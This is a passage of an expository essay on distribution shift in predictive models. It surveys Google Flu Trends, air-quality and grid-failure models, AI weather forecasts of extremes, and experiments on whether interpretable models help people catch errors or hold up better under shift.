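Governments sometimes cause the shift deliberately. In *Danger Ahead* (2018), Koepke and Robinson argue that bail reform makes older records misleading because it changes the risks the scores are supposed to estimate. Suppose 20% of a group of defendants used to miss their court dates, and text-message reminders reduce this to 10%. A score trained on the old records will still predict 20%. If judges detain these defendants because of that figure, the new records will lack the cases needed to show that the reminders work and to correct the score.

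This is the asthma problem in reverse, because the records predate the reminders. Someone who knows about the reminders can question a readable score but can't work out the new risk from those records.

Retraining is the obvious remedy, and public methods make it cheaper because a state can fit its own points table without buying a new product. Defendants can also check the result. New York City nevertheless used one pretrial score from 2003 until 2020 without updating it. Small counties may have too few cases to train a model, so Wang and colleagues suggest that states do it. Even then, a score that predicts arrests over two years can be trained only on people whose two years are over, so it always reflects slightly earlier conditions. Because its labels are arrests, retraining will adjust it to changes in policing as readily as to changes in crime.

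## Forecasting influenza, air quality, grid failures and weather

Every forecasting model has the problem that made the risk scores go out of date, because developers fit it to the past and use it on a future that may be different. A diagnostic model may be used for years at a clinic where little changes, but a forecasting model never gets another case from the training period. Rudin and Carlson write that training data almost never come from exactly the distribution of interest, but that models typically work as long as the two distributions are close. Forecasters find out only afterwards how close the distributions were, since even a test on the most recent year covers only changes that have already happened.

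### Google Flu Trends

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collects reports from doctors on the share of visits that involve influenza-like illness, and publishes the figures one to two weeks later. In 2008, Google began estimating the current figure from searches, with a delay of about a day.

Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, describe how they chose the searches. They took the 50 million most common queries in the United States and calculated each one's share of all searches, week by week, in nine regions. They then tested how well each query alone could reproduce the CDC's figures, ranked the queries, and added up the best ones. A sum of the top 45 did best on weeks left out of the fitting. With $Q(t)$ as the combined share of searches in week $t$ and $I(t)$ as the share of doctor visits, the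 final model was

$$\operatorname{logit} I(t)=\alpha\,\operatorname{logit} Q(t)+\varepsilon$$

where the logit is the log-odds, $\varepsilon$ is the error, and a single coefficient $\alpha$ served the whole country. The estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures in the 2007–08 season, which the developers had not used for fitting.

The procedure did not require queries to be related to flu. The top 100 included searches about high school basketball, and number 81 was "oscar nominations". Americans search for both in winter, when flu also peaks. Performance dropped steeply when the developers added the Oscars query, and neither topic was in the final 45, which all seemed related to illness. But winter timing also raised the rank of medical queries. If people search for cough medicine mainly because they have colds, those searches can track flu for years without depending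 on it, and they look like much more plausible predictors of flu than basketball searches do.

A formula that Rudin and Carlson use to explain overfitting shows how little protection the data gave. If developers choose among $|\mathcal F|$ fixed models using $n$ independent examples, then with probability $1-\delta$ the true error of every model, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most its training error plus

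$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal F|+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

If each query counts as one model and $\delta$ is 0.05, Google's 1,152 data points give a margin of 0.09, which is small even with 50 million candidates. But those points came from 128 weeks in nine regions, covering only four winters, and flu tends to rise and fall in all regions together. If each winter counts as one example, the margin is 1.6, which guarantees nothing because the scale ends at 1. The formula also assumes that future weeks come from the same distribution as past ones.

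In the spring of 2009, a new H1N1 flu strain spread through the United States outside the usual season, and Flu Trends largely missed it. The CDC had supplied no regional figures for weeks outside the flu season, so the developers had fitted the model only to in-season weeks. A flu wave in warm weather was therefore a diversity shift, and search volume would have stayed low for any query that merely followed the calendar. Google rebuilt the model that autumn with many more queries.

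The rebuilt model erred in the other direction. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues report in *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014) that its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011. At one point in the winter of 2012–13 they were more than double the CDC's figure. Lazer and colleagues suspect that changes to Google's search engine contributed. Google had begun to suggest related searches and to show possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms, and both could produce more flu queries without more flu. Ginsberg and colleagues had also warned that worried but healthy people might search for flu during a pandemic. In either case the queries were familiar but their link with illness had changed, so this was a correlation shift.

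Google revised the model again in 2013, but Lazer's team found that its estimates were still too high the following winter. A version announced in 2014 used the CDC's figures as the season went on. Google stopped publishing estimates in 2015.

### Last week's figure

In *Transparent Modeling of Influenza Incidence* (2022), Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues compared Flu Trends with a very simple rule, which predicts that this week's share of flu-related visits will equal the most recent week's. From 2007 to 2015, the rule's average error was 0.20 percentage points, compared with 0.38 for Flu Trends.

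Opacity is probably not why Flu Trends lost, although they present the result as a success for transparent rules. Patel, one of its developers, calls it "a simple linear model" in the New York Academy of Sciences' *Epidemiologists Tackle Influenza with Data*. Google did keep the 45 queries secret, as Lazer and colleagues complained, so outsiders could not look for suspicious ones. A published list might have helped them find a winter cue, but nobody could have used it in 2009 to predict that Google would change its search suggestions two years later.

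The simple rule has a different advantage because every new report corrects it. If the true figure rises from 2% to 2.4% and then 3%, the rule is wrong by 0.4 and 0.6 points, and these errors don't accumulate. Flu Trends could overestimate for two years because its weekly calculation didn't compare its estimates with doctors' reports. A rule that always predicted 2% would miss every epidemic, though it would be even easier to understand than a rule that repeats last week's figure.

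Despite its low average error, the rule also misses sudden rises. When flu takes off and the share jumps from 2% to 4% in a week, the forecast is off by two points just when a hospital needs a warning. The rule can never predict a rise before it appears in the reports, but search data could, in principle, make that possible.

Lazer and colleagues tested whether the searches still contained useful information. Over their test period, the average error was 0.486 points for Flu Trends, 0.311 for a forecast based on older CDC reports and the time of year, and 0.232 for a model that combined the two. The searches were therefore still useful, but they needed continual correction.

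Yang, Santillana and Kou, in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*, built that correction into the model. ARGO stands for "autoregression with Google search data". Apart from some rescaling of the inputs, its estimate for week $t$ is

$$\hat y_t=\mu+\sum_{j=1}^{52}a_j\,y_{t-j}+\sum_{i=1}^{100}b_i\,X_{i,t}$$

where $\mu$ is a constant, $y_{t-j}$ is the reported flu level $j$ weeks earlier and $X_{i,t}$ is the volume of search term $i$. Each week the model is fitted afresh to the previous two years, with a penalty that sets most of the coefficients to zero. If a search term stops following flu, its coefficient shrinks as the old weeks drop out of the window. ARGO was more accurate than Flu Trends, and also more accurate than simply repeating the previous week's figure.

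ARGO has up to 152 coefficients, which change every week, so it is harder to read than either of its rivals. Its success suggests that recent observations and regular refitting matter more here than simplicity. But ARGO is still a linear model, and none of these comparisons included an opaque model with the same recent data and weekly refitting, so they don't show whether readability itself made any difference.

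### Smoke in California

During the California wildfires of 2018, Google displayed air quality predictions from the company BreezoMeter's proprietary model. According to Rudin, the model rated the air as ideal for outdoor activities when several other models rated it as dangerously bad and people were finding ash on their cars. She writes that the US Environmental Protection Agency's free air quality index would have given a reliable result.

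A map in UC Davis' *Making Sense of Air Quality Sensors* shows how bad the smoke was on 15 November 2018, with very unhealthy to hazardous air across the Sacramento and Bay Area regions. But the map doesn't show what BreezoMeter predicted, and Rudin doesn't date the faulty rating, so the rating can't be matched to the map.

The cause is unknown too. The model may have relied on something like traffic, which usually correlates with pollution but has little to do with a forest fire. Its training data may not have included such dense smoke, or a data feed may have failed. Rudin complains that outsiders will never find out, and that BreezoMeter might not have developed the product if it had been forced to publish its models. This is a good argument for disclosure, but it doesn't show that the failure was a Clever Hans error.

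Besides being public, the agency's index had the advantage of staying close to the latest instrument readings, like the flu rule. The Sacramento Metropolitan Air Quality Management District explains that the agency's NowCast method averages over a longer period when air quality is stable and a shorter one when it is changing quickly, as in a fire. If a monitor reads 10 for ten hours and then 100 and 200 as smoke arrives, the average over all twelve hours is 33, while the average over the last two is 150.

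### Cables and manholes in New York

Rudin took part in a large project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The data included free-text trouble tickets, results from a new manhole inspection programme, and accounting records for cables going back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The team gained much more by interpreting the results, fixing the data and refitting the models. This process exposed errors in the dataset and false assumptions about how the data had come about. In the end, the most accurate models used only a few meaningful features.

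If clerks opened a ticket for every visit to a manhole, including routine ones, a model would learn that manholes with many tickets are risky, partly because crews keep going back to places that have already failed. An engineer who saw "number of tickets" at the top of a short list could ask what a ticket was, and the team could then count only the tickets that reported a fault. If the list had 500 features, the engineer might never ask about that one.

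As in the asthma case, reading a model exposed problems that would have affected any algorithm trained on the same records, but here the team could fix the records. Rudin accepts that opaque models can help during development, for instance by showing what accuracy is possible.

Rudin doesn't say how large the gains on the grid project were. She also doesn't describe a second team that cleaned the same records using an opaque model and attribution maps, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the model's readability and how much from months of careful attention to the data. Both this case and the BreezoMeter one come from her paper arguing for interpretable models, and she worked on the grid project herself. They are plausible illustrations, but much weaker evidence than the flu comparisons, where other researchers could recalculate the errors.

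### Storms missing from the training data

Weather forecasting is a harder test because its best new models are deep neural networks. They learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's past weather, to predict the state of the atmosphere six or twelve hours ahead, then use each prediction as the input for the next. Older systems calculate the forecast from the laws of physics. Once trained, the networks are thousands of times faster than those systems, and they now often score better on average.

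Average scores depend mostly on ordinary weather. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested how well a model forecasts storms stronger than any in its training data. They used FourCastNet, a network that needs little enough computing power to be trained repeatedly. From the data for 1979 to 2015, they removed every sample in which air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which removed roughly all cyclones of Category 3 or above. This took out a quarter of the samples, so they also trained a control version on data with a random quarter removed but all the strong storms kept. They trained each version five times from different random starts.

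The test set had 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, with pressures below 970 hPa. The full and control versions forecast their growth fairly well, although they somewhat underestimated it. In forecasts from the version trained without strong cyclones, the storms deepened until they neared the 988 hPa limit and then nearly stopped deepening, with pressures barely falling below 980 hPa. A coastal town relying on those forecasts would have prepared for a moderate hurricane. When the researchers started this version from a storm already past the limit, it forecast that the storm would weaken.

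This version did about as well as the others on global weather, weaker cyclones and even the tracks of strong cyclones, so the usual scores would not have revealed the problem. However, the problem came from a gap in the training data rather than a shortcut.

The network did transfer some knowledge between oceans. When strong storms were removed from the training data for only the western Pacific, or only the North Atlantic, the network still forecast that Category 5 storms there would intensify, often to well below 970 hPa. In the western Pacific, its forecasts for 3 of 13 storms were about as good as those of the full version. Deep low-pressure systems outside the tropics were in all the training sets but didn't help. They form by a different process, and their wind speed and pressure are related differently. The network seems able to generalize from similar storms in another ocean, but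 not from weather systems that merely have the same pressure.

### Record heat

Record-breaking weather is a natural alternative to the artificial test of removing storms from the data. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, collected every case in 2018 and 2020 in which temperature or wind broke the 1979–2017 record for that place and month. They counted 162,751 heat records in 2020, treating each grid cell and time separately. They compared three leading AI models with HRES, the high-resolution physical forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts.

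Most of the AI models forecast temperature better than HRES overall, but HRES was better on record-breaking events at almost every lead time. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. In the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes*, Zhang compares this to an "implicit ceiling".

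Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) dispute this conclusion in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*. The networks in Zhang's study each give a single forecast and were trained to minimise squared error, which pushes their forecasts towards the average of the possible outcomes. An HRES forecast is one physically possible outcome.

Suppose that on each of 100 days there is a 30% chance of 42°C and a 70% chance of 38°C, and that the local record is 40°C. The forecast with the lowest squared error is 39.2°C every day. It uses exactly the right probabilities but never predicts a record, so it appears to have a ceiling. A forecast that picks one of the two temperatures at random, with the same odds, predicts about 30 records, the correct number, but only about nine of them on the right days.

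Wessel and colleagues point to a similar effect within the physics-based system. The European Centre also runs an ensemble of 50 forecasts with slightly different starting conditions. On record-breaking days, the ensemble average has a much larger error than HRES, though both come from the same physics. Averaging alone can therefore produce part of what Zhang observed.

A fairer comparison uses ensembles on both sides and scores the probabilities they give. For an event such as a new record, the Brier score is

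$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

where $p_i$ is the forecast probability and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. In the example, a forecaster who gives 30% every day scores 0.21, one who always rules out a record scores 0.30, and the random picker scores about 0.42.

Wessel and colleagues compared forecasts of land temperatures in 2022 from two AI ensembles and the physical ensemble. They also included the physical ensemble with a statistical correction for its usual errors, since weather services rarely use the raw output. The first column of figures is for forecasts three days ahead, and the second is for forecasts from 12 hours to five days ahead.

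| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score for heat records | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Physical, raw | baseline | 39–45% |
| Physical, corrected | 14% | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen (AI) | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 (AI) | 24% | 9–17% |

The result depends partly on which data the forecasts are checked against. The table uses the European Centre's own analysis of each day's weather, which contained 795,818 heat records in 2022. ERA5 contained 622,799, and only 317,268 were in both. Measured against ERA5, the AI ensembles lost most of their lead, and for some forecast times they did worse than the physical ensemble. Measured against 5,778 weather stations, they were ahead again, by 7% to 19% on records. The station result is probably the most convincing, because neither AI model trained directly on those readings.

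Wessel and colleagues don't claim that AI models can extrapolate without limit, and their results are consistent with Sun's because heat records are local. London's temperature in July 2022 was a record for the city, but the training data contained many hotter days elsewhere. Sun's network could also learn from similar events in other places, and it failed when its training data contained no such events anywhere in the tropics.

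The newer models also remain weak on cyclones. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* that WeatherNext 2 predicted the probabilities of storm locations better than the physical ensemble for about 90% of 41 cyclones in 2025. But it underestimated the strongest winds, while the physical ensemble's average error in peak wind stayed below 10%. One likely reason is that ERA5 underestimates cyclone winds, so the networks may have learned the error from their training data. Another benchmark, which they cite, found that an American physical ensemble predicted tracks better than the AI ensembles tested.

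### Known laws and readable models

A physical model can forecast a storm unlike any on record because its equations hold at any wind speed. Above the layer of air nearest the ground, for example, the winds of a cyclone approximately satisfy

$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r}=\frac{V^2}{r}+fV$$

where $V$ is the wind speed at distance $r$ from the centre, $Z$ is the height of a surface of constant pressure, $g$ is gravity and $f$ reflects the Earth's rotation. At 50 kilometres from the centre and about 20 degrees latitude, a wind of 40 metres per second needs a pressure surface that rises by 3.5 metres per kilometre. For 80 metres per second, the slope has to be 13.5. Nobody needs to have observed the second storm to work that out.

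Sun and colleagues found that FourCastNet violated this balance near the centre of its storms about as badly when it was trained on all the data as when it was trained without strong cyclones. The missing physics therefore doesn't explain the difference between the two versions, and making the network satisfy this one equation might not have fixed its forecasts.

Physical models are hard to classify as either interpretable or opaque. Rudin says physical constraints can help make a model interpretable, but HRES could also count as a black box by her definition. A forecaster can understand each of its equations and still be unable to follow the calculation across millions of grid points, with approximations for clouds and other processes too small for the grid. The AI models also depend on physics, since a physical model helped produce ERA5 and most AI models still take their starting conditions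 from a physical model.

HRES can predict values beyond past records because of what its equations require, whether or not anyone can follow a particular forecast. A readable model can do this only if someone builds that ability in. For example, a curve fitted to past temperatures might be easy to understand but go flat above the hottest day in the data.

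## Tests of whether interpretable models help

The asthma rule and the manhole records suggest that reading a model can expose faults, but measuring how much this helps requires controlled experiments. Some test whether people notice a model's errors more often when they can see how it works, and others test whether readable models lose less accuracy than opaque ones when the data change.

### Showing people the formula

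In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 lay people recruited online. Most participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression, an interpretable model. Some saw its coefficients and others saw only its predictions. The predictions didn't depend on whether the coefficients were visible, so any difference in how these groups behaved came from the presentation.

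The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. This worked well for ordinary apartments but ignored the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so the model priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms $700,000 above an otherwise identical one with a single bathroom. The researchers used apartments like this to test whether people would correct a large mistake.

| Experiment | Participants | What was distinctive | Correction of the largest errors when coefficients were visible |
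|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Worse |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical US levels | Worse |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before seeing the model | No difference |
| 4 | 800 | Some people got a warning about unusual apartments | Worse without the warning, no difference with it |

In the first two experiments, people who saw the coefficients of a two-feature version of the model were the best at guessing its predictions, but understanding the model did not help them correct it. For the three-bathroom apartment, people who saw the coefficients stayed closer to the inflated price than people who didn't. For a less unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the two groups moved away from the model's price by similar amounts.

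Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd floor plan. This fits the last two experiments, where the difference disappeared when people had already thought about each apartment or saw a warning. Anchoring is another possible explanation, because people in the first two experiments had to guess the model's prediction before giving their own price, and those who knew the coefficients would have guessed high. But anchoring can't be the whole explanation, because the difference remained in the fourth experiment, which left out that step.

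The model in these experiments failed on a combination of features that was rare or absent in its training data, which is closer to diversity shift. This was not a Clever Hans error, because bathrooms are a valid reason for a higher price. To catch it, participants had to notice that the apartment was unusual. They might have done better at spotting a coefficient for something plainly irrelevant, such as the number of photographs in the advertisement.

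The researchers saw from the model's coefficients that it would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they designed the test apartments accordingly. They write that this would have been harder with a black box. Seeing the formula therefore helped them find a fault, even though it hindered people who were trying to price an apartment. An engineer who audits a model before a hospital starts using it is in a position like the researchers', while a doctor who consults it about a patient is more like the people pricing apartments.

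Models also get harder to read as they grow. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) gave 1,000 people types of model that researchers usually consider interpretable, and asked them to work out a model's prediction for a given input, or how the prediction would change if the input changed slightly. Their answers were less accurate when the model needed more arithmetic operations. This is a reason to doubt that a model with 1,000 terms is readable just because each term is, although someone checking an additive model doesn't have to calculate every prediction by hand.

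### Clinicians and biased predictions

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a biased model. According to The Hospitalist, the participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read nine short case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Of the participants, 226 were randomly assigned to see image-based explanations with the model's predictions, and the other 231 saw predictions alone.

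When the predictions came from a standard model and included explanations, the clinicians' accuracy was 4.4% higher than without AI. When the predictions were systematically biased, accuracy was 11.3% lower, and Jabbour and colleagues found that explanations did not reduce the harm. The study tested post hoc explanations given to users, not interpretable models, but it shows that a biased model can lead trained professionals to make worse diagnoses in their own field, even when they see explanations of its predictions.

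The 4.4% gain combines the effect of the prediction with that of the explanation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of such studies, describes an experiment that separates the two. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans unaided, then with a model's prediction, and then with the prediction and a SmoothGrad attribution map. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction, and to 88.5% when the map was added, though the second increase was not statistically significant. Since the three conditions came in a fixed order, even the small gain from the map could partly reflect practice.

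The review rated only eight studies, or 15.7% of those it assessed, as having a low risk of bias. Many experiments with explanations measure something other than error detection, such as trust or satisfaction. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, for instance, used only cases in which the model's advice was correct, so an explanation that made people agree with everything would have done well.

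### Professionals looking for faults

Auditors have more time than users and expect to find something wrong. Adebayo's participants came closer to this role, and most of them didn't reject a faulty classifier. However, they had post hoc explanations of an opaque network rather than a model they could read.

Data scientists do this kind of checking as part of their work. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur and colleagues (2020) watched 11 of them look for common problems in data and models, and surveyed 197. One of the study's two tools displayed the curves of a generalized additive model, and the other was SHAP, a post hoc method that scores each feature's contribution to a prediction. The data scientists often trusted the tools too much or misused them, and few could accurately describe what the plots showed. This is the most direct evidence here about auditors and readable models,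 and it suggests that showing people a model's curves is not enough, even when they are professionals. Researchers would have to give another group the same faults without the curves to find out whether data scientists would miss more with an opaque model.

### Accuracy before and after a shift

An interpretable model's simple form could also make it less sensitive to changes in the data, which would make it safer even if nobody inspected it. The obvious place to test this is tabular data, where interpretable models are about as accurate as opaque ones.

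*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) assembles 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks from public data. In each task, a model trains on data from some groups of people or institutions, and part of the test data comes from a group left out of training. For example, a model might learn from students at some schools and then make predictions about students at others. The table shows the change in accuracy from the familiar groups to the new one, in percentage points, for the best of the tuned boosted-tree models.

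| What the model predicts | What differs in the new data | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a student's next answer is correct | School | −34.5 |
| Whether a borrower repays a home-equity loan | Estimated credit risk | −22.6 |
| Whether a diabetic patient returns to hospital within 30 days | Source of admission | −5.9 |
| Whether a person has diabetes | Race | −4.5 |
| Whether a person voted | Region | −2.6 |
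| Whether a worker earns at least $56,000 | Region | −1.3 |

Gardner and colleagues picked datasets on which the accuracy of good models changed significantly under shift, so the table doesn't show how common such losses are. They compared 19 methods, including boosted trees, neural networks and methods designed to cope with shift, such as Group DRO. Accuracy before the shift was correlated with accuracy after it, with a coefficient of 0.81 across all tasks and methods. No method consistently did better than ordinary boosted trees.

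This correlation partly reflects differences in difficulty between tasks. Suppose two models score 90% and 91% on an easy task before a shift, and 86% and 85% after it. On a hard task they score 70% and 71% before, and 66% and 65% after. The correlation over all four pairs of scores is 0.995, although on each task the model that was better before the shift is worse after it. A developer choosing between two models for one task would need the correlation within that task.

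Much of the lost accuracy in TableShift is associated with label shift, a change in how common each outcome is. Accuracy before the shift and this change together explain 99% of the variation in accuracy afterward. Label shift can lower accuracy even if the model classifies each kind of case as well as before. For example, a model that detects 60% of ill patients and correctly clears 95% of healthy ones is right 91.5% of the time if 10% of patients are ill, but 81% of the time if 40% are.

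The special methods often lost less accuracy after the shift, but mainly because they were less accurate before it, not because they were more accurate afterward. A model that guesses at random loses no accuracy, so evidence that interpretable models are more robust has to include the accuracy after the shift as well as the size of the drop.

TableShift doesn't test that claim, because none of its 19 methods was a scoring system, a rule list or an additive model. If interpretable models follow the same pattern, they should lose about as much accuracy under distribution shift as similarly accurate opaque models. The crime scores that moved between Florida and Kentucky roughly fit this prediction.

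### Newer opaque models

Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine tabular foundation models, including versions of TabPFN and TabICL, on three of the TableShift datasets. They report that AUC fell by 0.003 to 0.060. It fell most for predicting high lead levels in children's blood, where the new data differed in household poverty, and least for predicting who voted.

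The home-equity loans, where boosted trees had lost 22.6 points of accuracy, fell in between. Label shift alone doesn't change the AUC, so much of the earlier loss may have come from a change in the share of borrowers who repaid. This evidence is weak because the two studies used different models and different measures.

Models pretrained on real tables had a mean drop of 0.019, compared with 0.012 for those pretrained on artificial ones. But their median AUC after the shift was slightly higher (about 0.78 versus 0.77), so here too the models with the larger drop were the better choice. The results are incomplete, since two of the nine models needed too much computation for the voting data. Loza and colleagues are also inconsistent, writing that every model got worse but reporting that some improved slightly.

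Training an opaque model to expect shifts hasn't solved the problem either. Nguyen and colleagues tested a version of TabPFN whose artificial training data changed over time. Every shift that had harmed the original model also harmed this one, and it did measurably worse than the original on three datasets, including Waterbirds. Recent opaque models still have room for improvement, but neither study compared them with an interpretable model.

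### Cutting holes in the data

Dimitriadis and colleagues compared an interpretable model with an opaque one under distribution shift. They started with 48 datasets with numeric inputs and outcomes, and were able to cut a suitable hole in 40 of them. They trained each model on the points around the hole and tested it on the points inside.

The researchers used an evolutionary algorithm to search for regions of the data where outcomes would be hard to predict from the rest. The algorithm proposed several regions, and a simple model was trained on the data outside each region and predicted the outcomes inside it. The algorithm then proposed new regions based on those where the simple model had done worst, and the process repeated. In 28 datasets the simple model averaged or copied the outcomes of the nearest training points, and in the other 12 it was a support vector machine, which fits a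 smooth surface. The researchers kept the hardest regions for the comparison.

An additive model may have an advantage when the training data lack a combination of two values but include each value separately. Suppose a dataset contains small old houses at $200,000, large old houses at $300,000 and small new houses at $250,000, but no large new houses. An additive model learns that size adds $100,000 and newness adds $50,000, so it predicts $350,000 for a large new house. A decision tree that splits the houses by size, and then splits only the small ones by age, predicts $300,000. The additive model is right if newness adds as much to the price of a large house as to that of a small one, but otherwise it may be wrong too.

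The opaque model was LightGBM, which adds up many decision trees. The measure was $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than the average outcome in the test set, and negative for worse ones. The researchers calculated each model's change in $R^2$ from an ordinary test to the hole, then subtracted LightGBM's change from the additive model's:

$$\Delta\Delta=\big(R^2_{\text{hole}}-R^2_{\text{ordinary}}\big)_{\text{additive}}-\big(R^2_{\text{hole}}-R^2_{\text{ordinary}}\big)_{\text{LightGBM}}$$

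A positive value means the additive model lost less. The average over 22 datasets was 0.247, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.048 to 0.488. A test based on resampling the datasets gave p = 0.006, and a t-test gave p = 0.023. The additive model lost less in 18 of the 22 datasets, and it also had the higher $R^2$ inside the hole in 16, so its smaller drop wasn't just due to a lower starting point. Without two of the datasets, the average would be 0.10.

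The result is less impressive when the other 18 datasets are included. Dimitriadis and colleagues excluded 12 because both models had a negative $R^2$ inside the hole, three because both scored above 0.9 there, and three because neither model reached 0.5 even on the ordinary test. These exclusions are sensible, since it matters little which of two useless models is worse, but a developer doesn't know in advance which kind of hole will occur. In the supplementary results, the additive model lost less in only six of the 18 excluded datasets, and in 24 of all 40. If each model were equally likely to lose less on any dataset, the additive model would do at least that well about 13% of the time.

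| Dataset | Additive, ordinary test | LightGBM, ordinary test | Additive, hole | LightGBM, hole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stock | 0.985 | 0.980 | 0.802 | 0.450 |
| treasury | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.904 | −0.275 |
| kin8nm | 0.611 | 0.824 | 0.119 | 0.474 |
| Bias-correction-r | 0.924 | 0.933 | 0.111 | 0.748 |
| cpu-small (excluded) | 0.977 | 0.979 | −231.8 | −5.47 |

On cpu-small, the additive model's squared error inside the hole was more than 200 times the error from predicting the average. Where there is no data to constrain it, a smooth curve can swing far from any value in the training data. A decision tree predicts averages of training outcomes, so a sum of trees is less likely to go that far wrong. The researchers had seen steep bends in some of their model's curves in regions without data, which were early signs of this problem.

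The experiment can't show that readability caused the advantage. LightGBM's predictions change in steps, so the additive model may have performed better because it was smooth, and a smooth opaque network might have done just as well. The additive model is also hard to read when there are many inputs, because it has a term for every pair. All the data were numerical, the holes were artificial, and the choice of simple model affected which datasets the researchers could make difficult.

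Dimitriadis and colleagues tested only diversity shift and left correlation shift for future work, so their result is not evidence about reliance on a confounder. An interpretable model can still rely on one. Suppose an additive model in the invented clinic has one term for the lung shadow and one for the marker. The marker is the stronger clue, so it changes the log-odds by 2.2 in either direction, while the shadow changes them by 1.4. The marker therefore decides every prediction. When staff start placing it at random, accuracy falls from 90% to 50%, as it would for an opaque model that used the marker. The additive model makes the marker's term visible, but this helps only if someone notices the term and sets it to zero. The remaining model would be right 80% of the time both before and after the change.

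### The missing experiment

An experiment to test whether readable models make Clever Hans errors easier to find and correct would have to combine parts of these studies. Researchers could plant confounders and check that each model relies on them, as Adebayo and colleagues did. They would train a readable and an opaque model on the same records and match them on ordinary test accuracy and on reliance on the confounders. Without the second match, auditors might find the confounders less often in the readable model only because it relied on them less.

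The participants should be people who check models professionally, such as data scientists working with doctors, and they shouldn't know whether there is a confounder or what it is. About half the models should be sound, because if all of them were faulty, a participant who rejected every model would get a perfect score. If participants reject 70% of the faulty models and 60% of the sound ones, they have learned very little from the inspection.

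One group of auditors would get the readable model, a second would get the opaque model with post hoc explanations, and a third would get the opaque model with no explanations but permission to run any test they liked. The third group matters because swapping markers or comparing hospitals can expose a shortcut without seeing how the model works. A fourth group could get the readable model with its curves attached to the wrong variables. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a similar check, in which clinicians received shuffled explanations without being told. If auditors were just as confident with the mislabeled curves, the real curves would be reassuring them without informing them.

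The cues should vary in how suspicious they look, from a hospital's name in a list of variables to an odd bend in an otherwise plausible curve. Some models should have a dozen terms and others 1,000, because an advantage that disappears in large models would be of little use for hospital records with thousands of variables.

The researchers would record how long each auditor took to name the confounder, and count those who hadn't named it by a deadline as failures. They would then time the auditors as they repaired the model. The repaired model has to be tested on data in which the confounder is no longer correlated with the label, because a successful repair can lower the measured accuracy on ordinary held-out data.

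Such a study would be feasible. If 50% of auditors found the confounder in an opaque model and 70% found it in a readable one, researchers would need about 93 auditors per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Four groups would require about 370 people, which is fewer than the clinicians in Jabbour's study. However, recruiting that many experienced auditors would be harder than recruiting lay people online.

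A separate comparison would not match the models on how much they rely on the confounder. Researchers would train many readable and opaque models of equal accuracy on the same contaminated records, then measure worst-group accuracy after breaking the link between the confounder and the outcome. Nobody would inspect or repair the models, so any advantage for the readable ones would come from their form.
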